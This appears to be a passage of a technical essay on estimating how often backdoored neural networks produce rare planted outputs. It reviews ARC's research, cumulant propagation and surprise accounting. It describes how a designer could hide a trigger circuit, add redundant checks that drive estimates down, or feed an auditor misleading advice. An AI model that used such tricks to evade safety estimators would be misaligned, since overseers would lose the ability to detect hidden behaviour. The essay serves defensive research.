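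A partial list can also make an estimate worse. In one of their examples, X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The list includes the covariance of X and Y and that of Y and Z, both 0.9, but omits that of X and Z. The estimator sets the missing covariance to 0 and calculates an average of −1.2 for (X − 2Y + Z)², which is impossible for a square. The default of 0 causes the error, because X and Z must be correlated if both are this strongly correlated with Y. A better default here is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a positive average.

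They know of no comparable repair for higher cumulants that avoids an exponential slowdown. In another example, X has mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0 and a fourth cumulant of 100. Setting the sixth cumulant to 0 again makes the average of a square negative, which is impossible. This is difficult to fix partly because a variable with a fourth cumulant of 100 could be an ordinary Gaussian that very rarely takes one enormous value. The sixth cumulant grows without limit as that value becomes rarer and larger. A trigger creates such a variable, so an estimator that has tracked the lower cumulants of a planted circuit has no safe default for the higher ones.

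### Independent linear features

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a different kind of summary, which models each layer's activations as a sum of independent linear features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a fixed pattern of values across the units. The summary stores each feature's pattern and a probability distribution for its strength. To generate activations from the summary, one draws a strength for each feature independently, multiplies each pattern by its strength and adds the results. There can be more features than units, and most are inactive on a typical input.

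To move to the next layer, the method looks for a new set of features that best describes what the current set becomes after the layer's two steps. It trains the new features to reduce a bound on the KL divergence, which it calculates from the current summary without drawing samples. Because this loss is calculated over the whole distribution, it always takes the trigger into account. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns features from recorded activations, and a practical number of recordings would almost certainly miss the trigger.

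This kind of summary could represent the planted circuit. It would need one feature for each of the twenty detectors, active on 1% of inputs, and a twenty-first feature that turns on all the detectors at once and is active on one input in a billion. The estimator would then return the correct rate of 10⁻⁹, but without the twenty-first feature it would return 10⁻⁴⁰.

Whether training would produce the twenty-first feature depends on how much it improves the fit. In the constructed network, leaving it out increases the KL divergence by about 7 × 10⁻⁸ nats, roughly as much as setting a single detector's firing rate to 1.004% instead of 1%. The increase is small because KL divergence is an average over inputs, and only one input in a billion contains the trigger. The fit on those inputs is very poor, since the summary assigns a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ to something that happens at a rate of 10⁻⁹,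 but the penalty grows only with the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is about 71. If the number of features is limited, training will do better to use them to describe ordinary inputs slightly more accurately.

The Alignment Research Center recognises this problem. Its example is a "lethality" feature that would be very informative about the risk of catastrophe but almost useless for describing typical activations. It would like to replace KL divergence with a loss that is more sensitive to differences that affect the probability of catastrophe, and it considers defining such a loss one of the major open questions for the approach. A loss for the constructed network would have to give extra weight to inputs on which many detectors fire together. Defining it would require knowing which detectors matter, or at least how the output depends on them.

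### Random networks, where these methods beat sampling

Cumulant propagation has been most successful on networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues study MLPs whose layers all have width n. They draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard initialization, and the inputs are also Gaussian. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates the average value of each output over all inputs.

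Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to achieve an error of about ε, and each run takes about n² operations for a network of width n, so the total is proportional to n²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation achieves the same error in time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster. The paper proves this for networks of fixed depth, for polynomial functions in place of the ReLU, and for error targets no larger than about 1/n. Smaller targets require a larger K, since the mean squared error shrinks roughly like 1/nᴷ.

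The experiments used ReLU networks and compared the estimates with averages over 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, cumulant propagation outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. This comparison is based on the number of arithmetic operations, and the unoptimised code often took longer to run than sampling.

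To test rare events, the experimenters replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, making the average output a probability. They gave cumulant propagation with K = 3 about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, or about 2 in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. It beat every other method tested until the probability fell to about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero. Fitting a Gaussian to the last function's input did worse than cumulant propagation, mostly because it ignored third and higher cumulants, which affect the tail even in a random network.

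The advantage shrinks with depth. With two hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000, but with eight hidden layers they fell behind it at K = 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a contest to improve on its estimators for random MLPs. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of methods for networks of width 256 and depth 32, lists moment and cumulant propagation as "closed as a competitor", although other entrants have continued to build on third-order cumulant propagation.

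### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to planted circuits

These methods work on random networks because each unit sums many small, unrelated contributions. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is close to Gaussian, and its higher cumulants shrink as the network gets wider. An estimator can then ignore cumulants above a certain order with little error. In the planted circuit, the weights select twenty units that share a common cause, and their joint cumulants hardly shrink as the order increases.

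The mathematical guarantee doesn't rule out a large error on such a circuit, because it covers only the average squared error over random draws of the weights. In a random network of width 256, a typical weight is about 0.09. The threshold unit in the constructed circuit has twenty weights of 1, and the probability of drawing twenty weights that large in those positions is below 10⁻⁵⁸⁰. A circuit with smaller weights would be less improbable, but it would still need twenty matching weights and 236 others close to zero. The estimator could therefore be completely wrong about every network of this kind without noticeably changing the average.

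Even a guarantee for each individual network would not help much if it only limited the mean squared error to the order of 1/n⁴. At width n = 256, that limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. An estimator that returned zero for a planted event with probability 10⁻⁹ would have a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸ and easily meet it. A useful guarantee for rare events would have to limit the error relative to the true probability.

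Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for networks at initialisation, before any training. They used its estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the guarantees no longer applied once the weights started to change. The Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, explains that specific higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can become much more important in a trained network. The Center suspects that the estimator could account for these deviations if it were given "advice" about which ones to track, updated with each step of training.

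Wu and colleagues suggest separating a network's weights into a structured part and a part that the estimator can treat as random, whether the weights were trained or chosen by an adversary. They think identifying the structured part will probably require access to the training history or to the process by which the adversary chose the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of the Center's plans, describes a similar approach, in which developers would monitor training to detect structure as it enters the model and convert it into advice for the estimator. Someone who has only the finished weights of a network with a planted circuit would have to find that structure some other way.

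## When two layers compute the same thing

The twenty detectors fire together because of a feature of the input distribution. But correlations can also arise inside a network whose input bits are all independent, as in the earlier circuit where x₂ appeared in both brackets. A shared input can also make an estimate too high. Christiano and colleagues give a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates outputs 1. Treating the gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the gates share an input and so agree more often than independent gates would.

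An estimator that tracks how often pairs of gates are 1 together can correct this. Correcting it is much harder when a network computes the same complicated function twice, in different layers.

### A check that always passes

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center credits an example of this to Thomas Read, one of the collaborators on the research. Let h be a pseudorandom function that takes an input x and returns one bit. It follows a fixed rule and returns 1 on half of all inputs, but no efficient procedure can tell its outputs from coin flips. The network has two layers, though in practice each might be a block of several:

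1. The first layer takes x and outputs both x and the bit y = h(x).
2. The second layer computes h(x) again from x, and outputs 1 if the result equals y.

The network outputs 1 on every input, but a layer-by-layer estimator gives this a probability of 0.5. The estimator starts with an accurate description of x. To describe the first layer's output exactly, it would need the joint distribution of x and y, which amounts to representing h. But h is too complicated for a Gaussian or a short list of features to express, so the estimator records only that y is 1 half the time and assumes that y is independent of x. At the second layer, it treats the recomputed bit as independent of y and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it estimates that the two bits match half the time.

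Tracking larger groups of variables may not help. In a constructed example, x consists of forty independent fair bits and h(x) is their parity, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Parity is too simple to be pseudorandom, but y is independent of any 39 of the bits. An estimator could track the joint cumulants of every group of up to forty variables and still detect no dependence between y and x.

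The Center attributes the error to approximating each layer separately. The method implicitly assumes that errors in different layers are uncorrelated, but here it makes the same approximation about the same bit twice.

### Forty checks

The error grows quickly with the number of checks. In another constructed example, the first layer computes forty different pseudorandom bits, and the second recomputes them and outputs 1 only if all forty match. Assuming independence, the estimated probability of outputting 1 is 2⁻⁴⁰ (about 9 × 10⁻¹³), but the output is always 1.

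A planted circuit could contain the same forty checks. Suppose its trigger appears on one input in a billion, and an estimator computes this rate correctly despite the common cause in the inputs. The designer then changes the circuit to force the planted output only when the trigger is present and all forty checks pass. The checks always pass, so the true rate is still 10⁻⁹, but the estimate falls to 10⁻⁹ × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻²². Ten more checks would lower the estimate by another factor of about a thousand.

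This is a particular problem if developers train the model to lower the estimate, as the Alignment Research Center proposes. If the estimator halves its answer for every repeated check, training could lower the estimate by adding more of them, without making the model safer.

### Modelling all layers together

To correct the estimate, the estimator has to account for the fact that both layers apply h to the same x. It can then treat h(x) as a single unknown bit. Whether that bit is 0 or 1, the second layer recomputes the value the first layer stored. Each case contributes ½, so the estimated probability of a match is ½ + ½ = 1. Applying the same reasoning to each of the forty checks raises the combined estimate from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 1.

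The estimator doesn't need to evaluate or analyze h. It still treats h(x) as a coin flip independent of x, but it makes this assumption once per bit rather than once for each place the network computes that bit.

A layer-by-layer estimator can't do this, because by the time it reaches the second layer it has kept only a distribution over x and y and discarded how the first layer produced y. The Alignment Research Center concludes that an estimator must model the activations of all layers simultaneously. This requires more bookkeeping, since a network with eight layers of 256 units has about 260,000 pairs of units within layers but 2.1 million pairs in total.

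Even tracking every pair is not enough. The version of covariance propagation that Christiano and colleagues describe for arithmetic circuits already stores the covariance of each value with every earlier value. As a constructed test, let u and v be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a circuit compute a = uv and later compute b = uv again. The method estimates the covariance of b with a as

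Cov(u, a) × E[v] + E[u] × Cov(v, a) = 0,

because u and v both have mean 0. It correctly gives a and b a variance of 1 each, so its estimate for the average of (a − b)² is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The true average is 0, because a and b are always equal. Three-way cumulants would correct this case, but a repeated product of three variables would need four-way cumulants, and so on.

Recognising directly that the circuit repeats a calculation would take less computation. Compilers do this routinely when a program contains the same expression twice. But a trained network is unlikely to contain two exact copies of a calculation, and the designer of a planted circuit could implement h in two different ways. Deciding whether two circuits compute the same function is computationally hard in general, so an estimator may depend on somebody pointing out the match.

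### Neyman's dilemma

An estimator that models all the activations together also has to deal with combinations that no input could produce, such as any x paired with the wrong value of h(x) in Read's network. The Center credits Eric Neyman with an example showing that an estimator runs into trouble whether it excludes these combinations or allows them.

Suppose first that the model of the activations gives some probability to impossible combinations. A network can check its own activations for consistency, and these checks always pass on real inputs, but the model would predict that they sometimes fail. As an illustration, if the model gives each of 1,000 checks an independent 1% chance of failing, it implies that all of them pass on only about 4 inputs in 100,000. An estimate for any behaviour that depends on the checks could then be completely wrong.

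If the model allows only combinations that some input produces, a distribution over the combinations is also a distribution over inputs, because each combination includes the input itself. The estimate is then the exact rate of the output on that distribution, which may differ somewhat from the stated one. This rate can be above zero only if at least one input produces the output, so any estimate above zero amounts to a proof that such an input exists. Estimating the probability was meant to avoid having to find such an input, but an estimator that cannot find one, or establish in some other way that one exists, has to answer zero.

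In Neyman's example, zero is clearly a poor answer. Somebody draws a function f at random from a collection in which half the functions are 0 on all N possible inputs, and the other half are 1 on a single input and 0 on the rest. No efficient method can tell the two kinds apart. The Center thinks a suitable collection of logical formulas, made of conditions on three variables each, would probably have these properties. The average rate at which such a function outputs 1 is

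½ × 0 + ½ × 1/N = 1/(2N),

and this is the reasonable estimate for a function drawn from the collection.

With N equal to a trillion possible inputs, the estimate of 1/(2N) is 5 × 10⁻¹³. It is never exactly right for a single function, because the true rate is either 0 or 10⁻¹². But if somebody draws a thousand functions and runs each on a trillion random inputs, about 500 of the functions will have a triggering input, and each of those will produce one hit on average. The estimate correctly predicts about 500 hits in total, whereas an estimator restricted to possible activations predicts none.

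When f is 0 everywhere, no distribution over inputs gives a rate of 1/(2N). The estimator must still return 1/(2N) for these functions because it cannot distinguish them from the others. It must therefore give some weight to the possibility that f outputs 1 somewhere, even when this is logically impossible. But it must give almost no weight to any particular impossibility, because a network might contain a check for that impossibility.

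### Moments that belong to no distribution

The Center suggests that estimates need not come from a probability distribution over activations. An estimator could store only high-level properties, such as moments, which are averages of activations and of their products. It would be acceptable for the stored moments to contradict one another, so that no distribution could have all of them, as long as the estimator had not detected any particular contradiction.

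A constructed example with three variables shows how this can happen. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1 with average 0, and suppose an estimator gives AB, BC and AC an average of −½ each. Each pair of variables is then equal with probability ¼, so the three probabilities add up to ¾. But at least one pair must always be equal, so the probabilities should add up to at least 1, and no distribution has these moments. An estimator could easily miss the contradiction because the moments pass a natural test. The square of any weighted sum of A, B and C has an estimated average of zero or more. The contradiction appears only in squares of more complicated expressions, such as (1 + AB + BC + AC)², which has an estimated average of −2.

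The sum-of-squares method, an established technique in optimisation, works with moments of this kind, called pseudomoments. It requires every squared expression up to a chosen degree to have a non-negative average. Raising the degree rules out more contradictions but takes more computation. The Alignment Research Center mentions the method in a footnote as an example of how its proposed estimator might look, but gives no algorithm for applying it to neural networks.

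Cumulant propagation is the closest thing to a working version, since its cumulants need not belong to any distribution. However, its contradictions are often easy to find, such as the negative averages for squares described earlier. Christiano and colleagues consider replacing such negative estimates with zero, but reject this because it discards the information behind the estimate. It can also make the estimate for a sum differ from the sum of the separate estimates. They think an estimator that respected sum-of-squares proofs would be a major step, but they do not have one.

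*Positivity-preserving extensions of sum-of-squares pseudomoments over the hypercube* (2020) makes some progress on a related problem in research on the sum-of-squares method. It starts with values for the average products of pairs of ±1 variables and derives values for larger products, partly by heuristic calculation. The approach runs into difficulty when the matrix of pairwise values has low rank, meaning that a few underlying factors account for all of them.

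The method of Wu and colleagues, which succeeded more recently with random networks, also works layer by layer, so it would have the same problem with Read's network. But random networks have independent weights, so two layers are extremely unlikely to compute the same complicated function.

Even so, Wu and colleagues have to treat one kind of repetition separately, and calculate each unit's variance (its covariance with itself) on its own. The variance is much larger than the unit's typical covariance with another unit, and an approximation that works well for two different units is too inaccurate for it. When they removed this adjustment and a second one, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

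The adjustment would not help with two units that happen to have identical weights. If their weighted sum is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 (again a constructed case), each unit has a variance of about 0.34 after the ReLU. The units are always equal, so their covariance is also about 0.34, but the method's second-order version estimates it at 0.25 and therefore predicts that the units will sometimes differ.

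The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, an interim technical update, describes methods that compete with sampling on several other problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas. These problems are also random, so they don't test the methods on a network where training or a designer has made two layers compute the same thing.

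## What argument about the weights would correct the estimate

Methods that beat sampling on random networks and formulas work only if the given network or formula is a typical product of a known random process. We treat it as a random draw from a set called the reference class. One way to correct an estimate is to show that the network belongs to a narrower class with a different average.

### A formula with one lopsided variable

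The Alignment Research Center works through this idea with the logical formulas described earlier, which are made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄". Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can even approximate, for every formula, how many variable settings make all the clauses true. For 100 clauses, the product of the 7/8s, about 1.6 in a million, is the exact average over random formulas of the fraction of settings that do.

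Now suppose that one variable, x, appears in 20 of the 100 clauses, always without a "not". Half of all settings make x true, which satisfies all 20 clauses at once and leaves only 80 to multiply. Compared with the original product, this changes the estimate by a factor of

½ × (8/7)²⁰ ≈ 7.2.

The settings in which x is false add only another 0.3%, because each of the 20 clauses then has two ways left to be true instead of three. The estimate rises from 1.6 to about 11.5 in a million.

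The new figure is also an exact average, over formulas in which x appears without a "not" in those 20 clauses and everything else is random. Someone who notices this pattern can make the correction without knowing how the pattern arose. If each "not" were placed by coin flip, only about one formula in a million would have this pattern, so it is reasonable to suspect that someone chose it deliberately.

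Correcting for several variables together is harder. One of the Center's methods fixes how many variables are true and then treats the clauses as independent. This accounts for an overall excess or shortage of negations, but misses an imbalance in a single variable. Another method combines the separate corrections by linear regression. It has a lower mean squared error on random formulas, but can return a probability below 0 or above 1.

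### Three steps for the planted circuit

The twenty-detector circuit needs the same kind of correction. All the calculations for it in this section are constructed examples that use the same figures as before, with each detector firing on 1% of inputs and the trigger appearing at a rate of q = 10⁻⁹. The argument has three steps.

The backdoored network's weights are not a random draw. In a random network of width 256, the chance of drawing the threshold unit's twenty large weights is below 10⁻⁵⁸⁰. A search for odd patterns will find some by luck, so we should allow for every set of twenty units and every unit they could feed. This multiplies the probability by about 10³², which still leaves it below 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Random networks are therefore the wrong reference class for this network.

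This proves that the network has structure, but not that the structure is dangerous. The contract recogniser described earlier also has a unit with several large, matching weights, and almost any trained network would fail the same test. Unusual weights also don't indicate whether the estimate is too high or too low.

The threshold unit computes an AND, because it adds twenty inputs with weight 1 and subtracts 19. The relevant quantity is therefore the joint probability that all twenty inputs are on, but this unit's weights don't determine its value. If the estimator then assumes the inputs are independent, it returns 10⁻⁴⁰.

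The argument about the AND is correct, but it makes the estimate worse. Mean propagation with an average variance gave an estimate 3,500 times too high, while the estimate that accounts for the AND is too low by a factor of 10³¹.

**The detectors share a cause.** Suppose the argument adds that a certain fact T, the presence of the trigger, holds on a fraction q of inputs and makes every detector fire. The estimator can then consider inputs with and without the trigger separately, as it did with x true and x false:

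P(all twenty fire) ≈ q × 1²⁰ + (1 − q) × (1/100)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁴⁰ ≈ q.

The argument still assumes independence, but only within each case. Without the second step, we could infer little about the output from the common cause. If the detectors fed an OR instead of an AND, the output would appear on about 18% of inputs with or without the trigger.

The third step usually needs a fact about the inputs as well as the weights, because the weights alone don't show how often the parts of the trigger appear together. If an earlier unit responded to the trigger and switched on all the detectors, more of the argument could be based on the weights, but the estimator would still need that unit's firing rate.

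The argument can be slightly wrong about how reliably the detectors fire, but leaving detectors out causes a much larger error. If each detector fires on only 90% of inputs with the trigger, independently of the others, the true rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an estimate of q is too high by a factor of eight. If the argument links only fifteen of the twenty detectors to the trigger, the estimator multiplies q by 1/100 for each of the other five and returns 10⁻¹⁹.

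A further argument could reverse the correction. Suppose the circuit contains a twenty-first unit that fires whenever the trigger is present and subtracts 1 from the sum. The trigger then never produces the output, the true rate is about 10⁻⁴⁰, and the three steps have replaced a good estimate with a bad one.

An estimator that used only the first two steps could still improve on 10⁻⁴⁰ by changing its reference class to all networks in which somebody has deliberately wired an AND over twenty detectors. If one in a thousand of these networks has a common cause that appears once in a billion inputs, the average rate is about 10⁻¹², almost entirely because of those few networks. But nobody knows the true fraction. The estimate would also be the same for every network in the class, so it would not help distinguish the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

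### The no-coincidence principle

These corrections assume that the first estimate was wrong for a reason that can be described. The Alignment Research Center's confidence that such reasons exist comes partly from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect there to be an explanation. The explanation need not be a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1, and mathematicians understand why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

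In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Take such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of that kind, and if the circuit behaved like a random reversible function, each would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. The probability that none of them does is roughly

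(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property anyway. One example is the circuit that flips every bit, where the reason is obvious from the structure.

The conjecture is that an efficient program, the verifier, can recognise such reasons when somebody points them out. It receives a circuit and a string of advice, and it must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the verifier accept.
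- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

"Reasonably short" means that the length grows at most polynomially with the size of the circuit. If the second condition covered every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. The actual condition is weaker and lets the verifier accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern, the estimated chance that it has the property is 1/e, or about 37%. Because the verifier has to accept every circuit that has the property, evidence of the n unchanged bits should be enough for it to accept this one. Acceptance therefore indicates a structure that could explain the property, much as the unusual weights in the planted circuit indicate a structure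 that could be harmful.

In the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one commenter objected that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them, citing Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some simple systems do is to run them. A defender of the conjecture replied that the principle does not cover every such fact. Ten bits can specify any one of about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen without any special reason. The principle applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely to be explained by the number of possibilities.

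The evidence so far is limited. The Center's researchers examined small reversible circuits with the property and could immediately see why they had it, but this may not hold for large circuits. According to the same discussion, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

Even if it is true, a tester may not be able to use it on the planted circuit. The gap between a true rate of 10⁻⁹ and an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ would call for an explanation, but a tester who can't measure the true rate doesn't know the gap exists. The tester can see only the unusual weights, which have many possible explanations.

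### Surprise accounting

Surprise accounting measures how good an explanation is. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines the total surprise, in bits, as the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains after the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit. An explanation is worth having if it removes more surprise than it adds.

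The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each read every input, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible input combinations, and the table shows how three successive observations explain this.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
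| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation is that the bottom half computes the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true. This is another circuit that computes the same thing twice, and presuming independence would give a 75% chance of TRUE. The second observation alone barely reduces the total, but it makes the third possible. Jacob Hilton built the circuit by copying and negating a random top half to make the bottom half, so he knows that 23 bits is about as low as the total should go. In general, an explanation is complete when its total surprise matches the amount of selection used to produce the behaviour.

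The totals depend on the reference class of possible gates. Noticing that the final gate is an OR counts as 1 bit only if each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If the class had included many other kinds of gate, the same observation would have counted as more bits.

Under surprise accounting, the first two steps of the correction are worthwhile for the planted circuit, but the third may not be. Drawing the threshold unit's weights at random would carry a surprise of more than 1,900 bits, while naming the twenty detectors takes only about 98. Including the common cause saves much less on average. When all twenty detectors fire, it reduces the surprise from 133 bits under independence to 30 bits, a saving of 103 bits. But this happens only once in a billion inputs, so the expected saving over a million inputs is about 0.1 bits. If describing the common cause takes even ten bits,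 the account has to cover about a hundred million inputs before the description saves more bits than it adds.

A search for the explanation with the lowest total surprise would therefore tend to leave out the trigger, for the same reason that training on KL divergence would leave out the twenty-first feature. In the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, someone replying on the Center's behalf suggested adjusting the explanation afterwards, using an objective that concentrates on the rare inputs that matter. They added that, for rare events like these, the Center was considering objectives other than surprise accounting.

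### Structure as compression

The explanation also has to be in a format the estimator can use. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives certain kinds of compression as the current best guess. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Random strings have the highest possible complexity, even though "it's random" covers everything important about them, so Kolmogorov complexity doesn't quite measure structure. A related measure, sophistication, is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. That set works like a reference class, so finding one for a network that looks unusual could show that the network is typical of a better-chosen class.

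The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* outlines how an estimator might use advice about a program's structure. Researchers would first find a method that needs no advice and works on every program that cannot be compressed and quickly rebuilt. For a program with more structure, the advice would be a compressed version of the program, and the estimator would apply the same method to that version.

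The threshold unit's 256 weights take up 4,096 bits at 16 bits each, but they compress well because twenty are 1 and the rest are 0. A list of the twenty positions is nearly enough to specify the unit. However, the list would be the same if those twenty inputs were independent. Compressing the weights therefore reveals the AND but can't reveal a common cause that exists only in the input distribution.

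A compressed description may also be impossible to find. For example, a pseudorandom generator could expand a 256-bit seed into all the weights of a network. Anyone with the seed could quickly rebuild the network, but if the generator is a one-way function (easy to compute and infeasible to reverse), nobody could recover the seed from the weights. Recovering it might not help anyway, because a network with pseudorandom weights should behave much like one with truly random ones. Deliberately obfuscated weights are a more serious problem because they can hide structure that affects behaviour.

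*Competing with sampling* expresses hope that a process running alongside training could find the compression, but its author is unsure whether there would be enough time. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls this part of the agenda half-baked and says the Center does not fully understand even one non-trivial example.

### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling* also sets a standard for how accurate an estimator with good advice should be. The estimator must be mechanistic, meaning that it derives its answer from the network's structure and never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of the term but gives an example. Suppose a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but running the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs gives 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1.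 A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing found so far in the structure justifies changing the estimate for the other inputs.

Advice is a description of the network's structure, which the estimator receives as an extra input. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for every architecture there is a mechanistic estimator, and for every setting θ of the weights a piece of advice π, such that:

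- the advice is at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights;
- the estimator takes at most a constant factor longer than running the network 1/ε² times, for any chosen ε;
- its mean squared error is no larger than sampling would have with 1/ε² runs.

The Center limits the length of the advice because it plans to learn the advice alongside the weights. It also thinks that an object with much more structure than its size could hold would itself be an outrageous coincidence.

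This version has a loophole, because the advice could simply state the answer. For the planted circuit, it could consist of the number 10⁻⁹, and the estimator would repeat it. Only somebody who already knew the true rate could write such advice. To prevent this, the Center gives the network a second input, the context c, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts:

average over c of (estimate − E[M(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var[M(c, x)],

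where E and Var are the mean and variance over x with c held fixed. The advice can't depend on c. If c is 64 bits long, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ contexts, and advice for a network with a trillion weights has nowhere near enough room to list an answer for each. It has to describe something about the network that helps with many questions.

The requirement is only for an average over contexts because a context could encode an arbitrary program, and the advice would contain nothing about that program. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that the estimator may need another n bits of advice to answer a very specific question that takes n bits to state. A question about the trigger is an example. Naming twenty words from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 340 bits, which is negligible beside a trillion weights, but only somebody who knows the trigger can supply those bits.

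The estimator does not need to be able to verify its advice. The Center justifies this with the example of a training process that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one with an extremely high average output. The advice can include the fact that this happened, but not a short explanation that the estimator could verify. In the Center's main plan, a trusted process would produce the advice during training. An auditor who got the advice from the designer of a planted circuit would be much worse off, because the designer could describe the twenty detectors accurately and leave out the trigger.

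### Whether matching sampling would be enough

Suppose the planted output appears at a rate of 10⁻⁹ in every context. The variance of the output is then also about 10⁻⁹. With enough time for a million runs, the principle allows a mean squared error of

10⁻⁹ / 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵.

Returning zero or 10⁻⁴⁰ gives a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, so either answer would meet the standard until the budget reached about a billion runs. Matching sampling is therefore not enough for a trigger this rare, because sampling also fails at any practical budget.

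Averaging over contexts can weaken the standard much further. Suppose the trigger matters in only one context in a thousand, and in the others the network outputs 0 or 1 about equally often, with a variance of ¼. Ignoring the trigger then adds 10⁻²¹ to the average squared error, which would violate the standard only at budgets above about 2.5 × 10²⁰ runs.

It helps that the principle requires the same advice to work for every value of ε, including those that correspond to a hundred billion runs or more. At those budgets, the estimator must account for the trigger and isn't allowed to extrapolate from the hits it has counted, so either the advice must describe the trigger or the estimator must find it in the time available. Only advice that describes the trigger would help testers with an ordinary budget.

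The Center expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, as in its example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions. This hope is reasonable, but it goes well beyond what the principle guarantees, so proving the principle would not show that the estimator does far better than sampling on the planted circuit.

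The Center's 2025 work on two-layer networks with a trained second layer comes closest to testing this. The Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work there, since the largest cumulants may be of high order when somebody can choose the second layer's weights freely. Its partial solution uses advice that summarises how the network's output depends on groups of inputs. There is room for this advice as long as the hidden layer has more units than the number of samples the estimator is compared against. With a million hidden units, that covers budgets of up to a million samples. At those budgets, an estimate of zero would still be accurate enough to pass if the trigger fires on one input in a billion. At the time of the update, the Center had not found an efficient way to compute the estimate from the advice.

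### Models with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* gives an idea of how well researchers can explain trained networks. It is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, that have learned simple algorithmic tasks. When the Center released the collection, the largest model it believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

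One of the studied networks has 10 parameters and reports which of two numbers is smaller. It makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs, a rate the researchers derived from the weights. The network's decision depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers. In some regions the two weights should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes in a thin wedge where the numbers are nearly the same. Measuring this error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs, whereas the derivation takes a handful of operations. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the selection that training applied.

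That analysis checks every region in which the network behaves differently, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation. For the 32-parameter network, which finds the second largest of three numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, which made the analysis roughly as efficient as sampling.

They could not accurately estimate the accuracy of a 432-parameter network that does the same task for ten numbers, even though they partly understood how it works. They worked out what five of its sixteen hidden units compute, such as the largest number so far, and used this to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. The Center would regard an estimate that matched sampling on the trained network as a major breakthrough.

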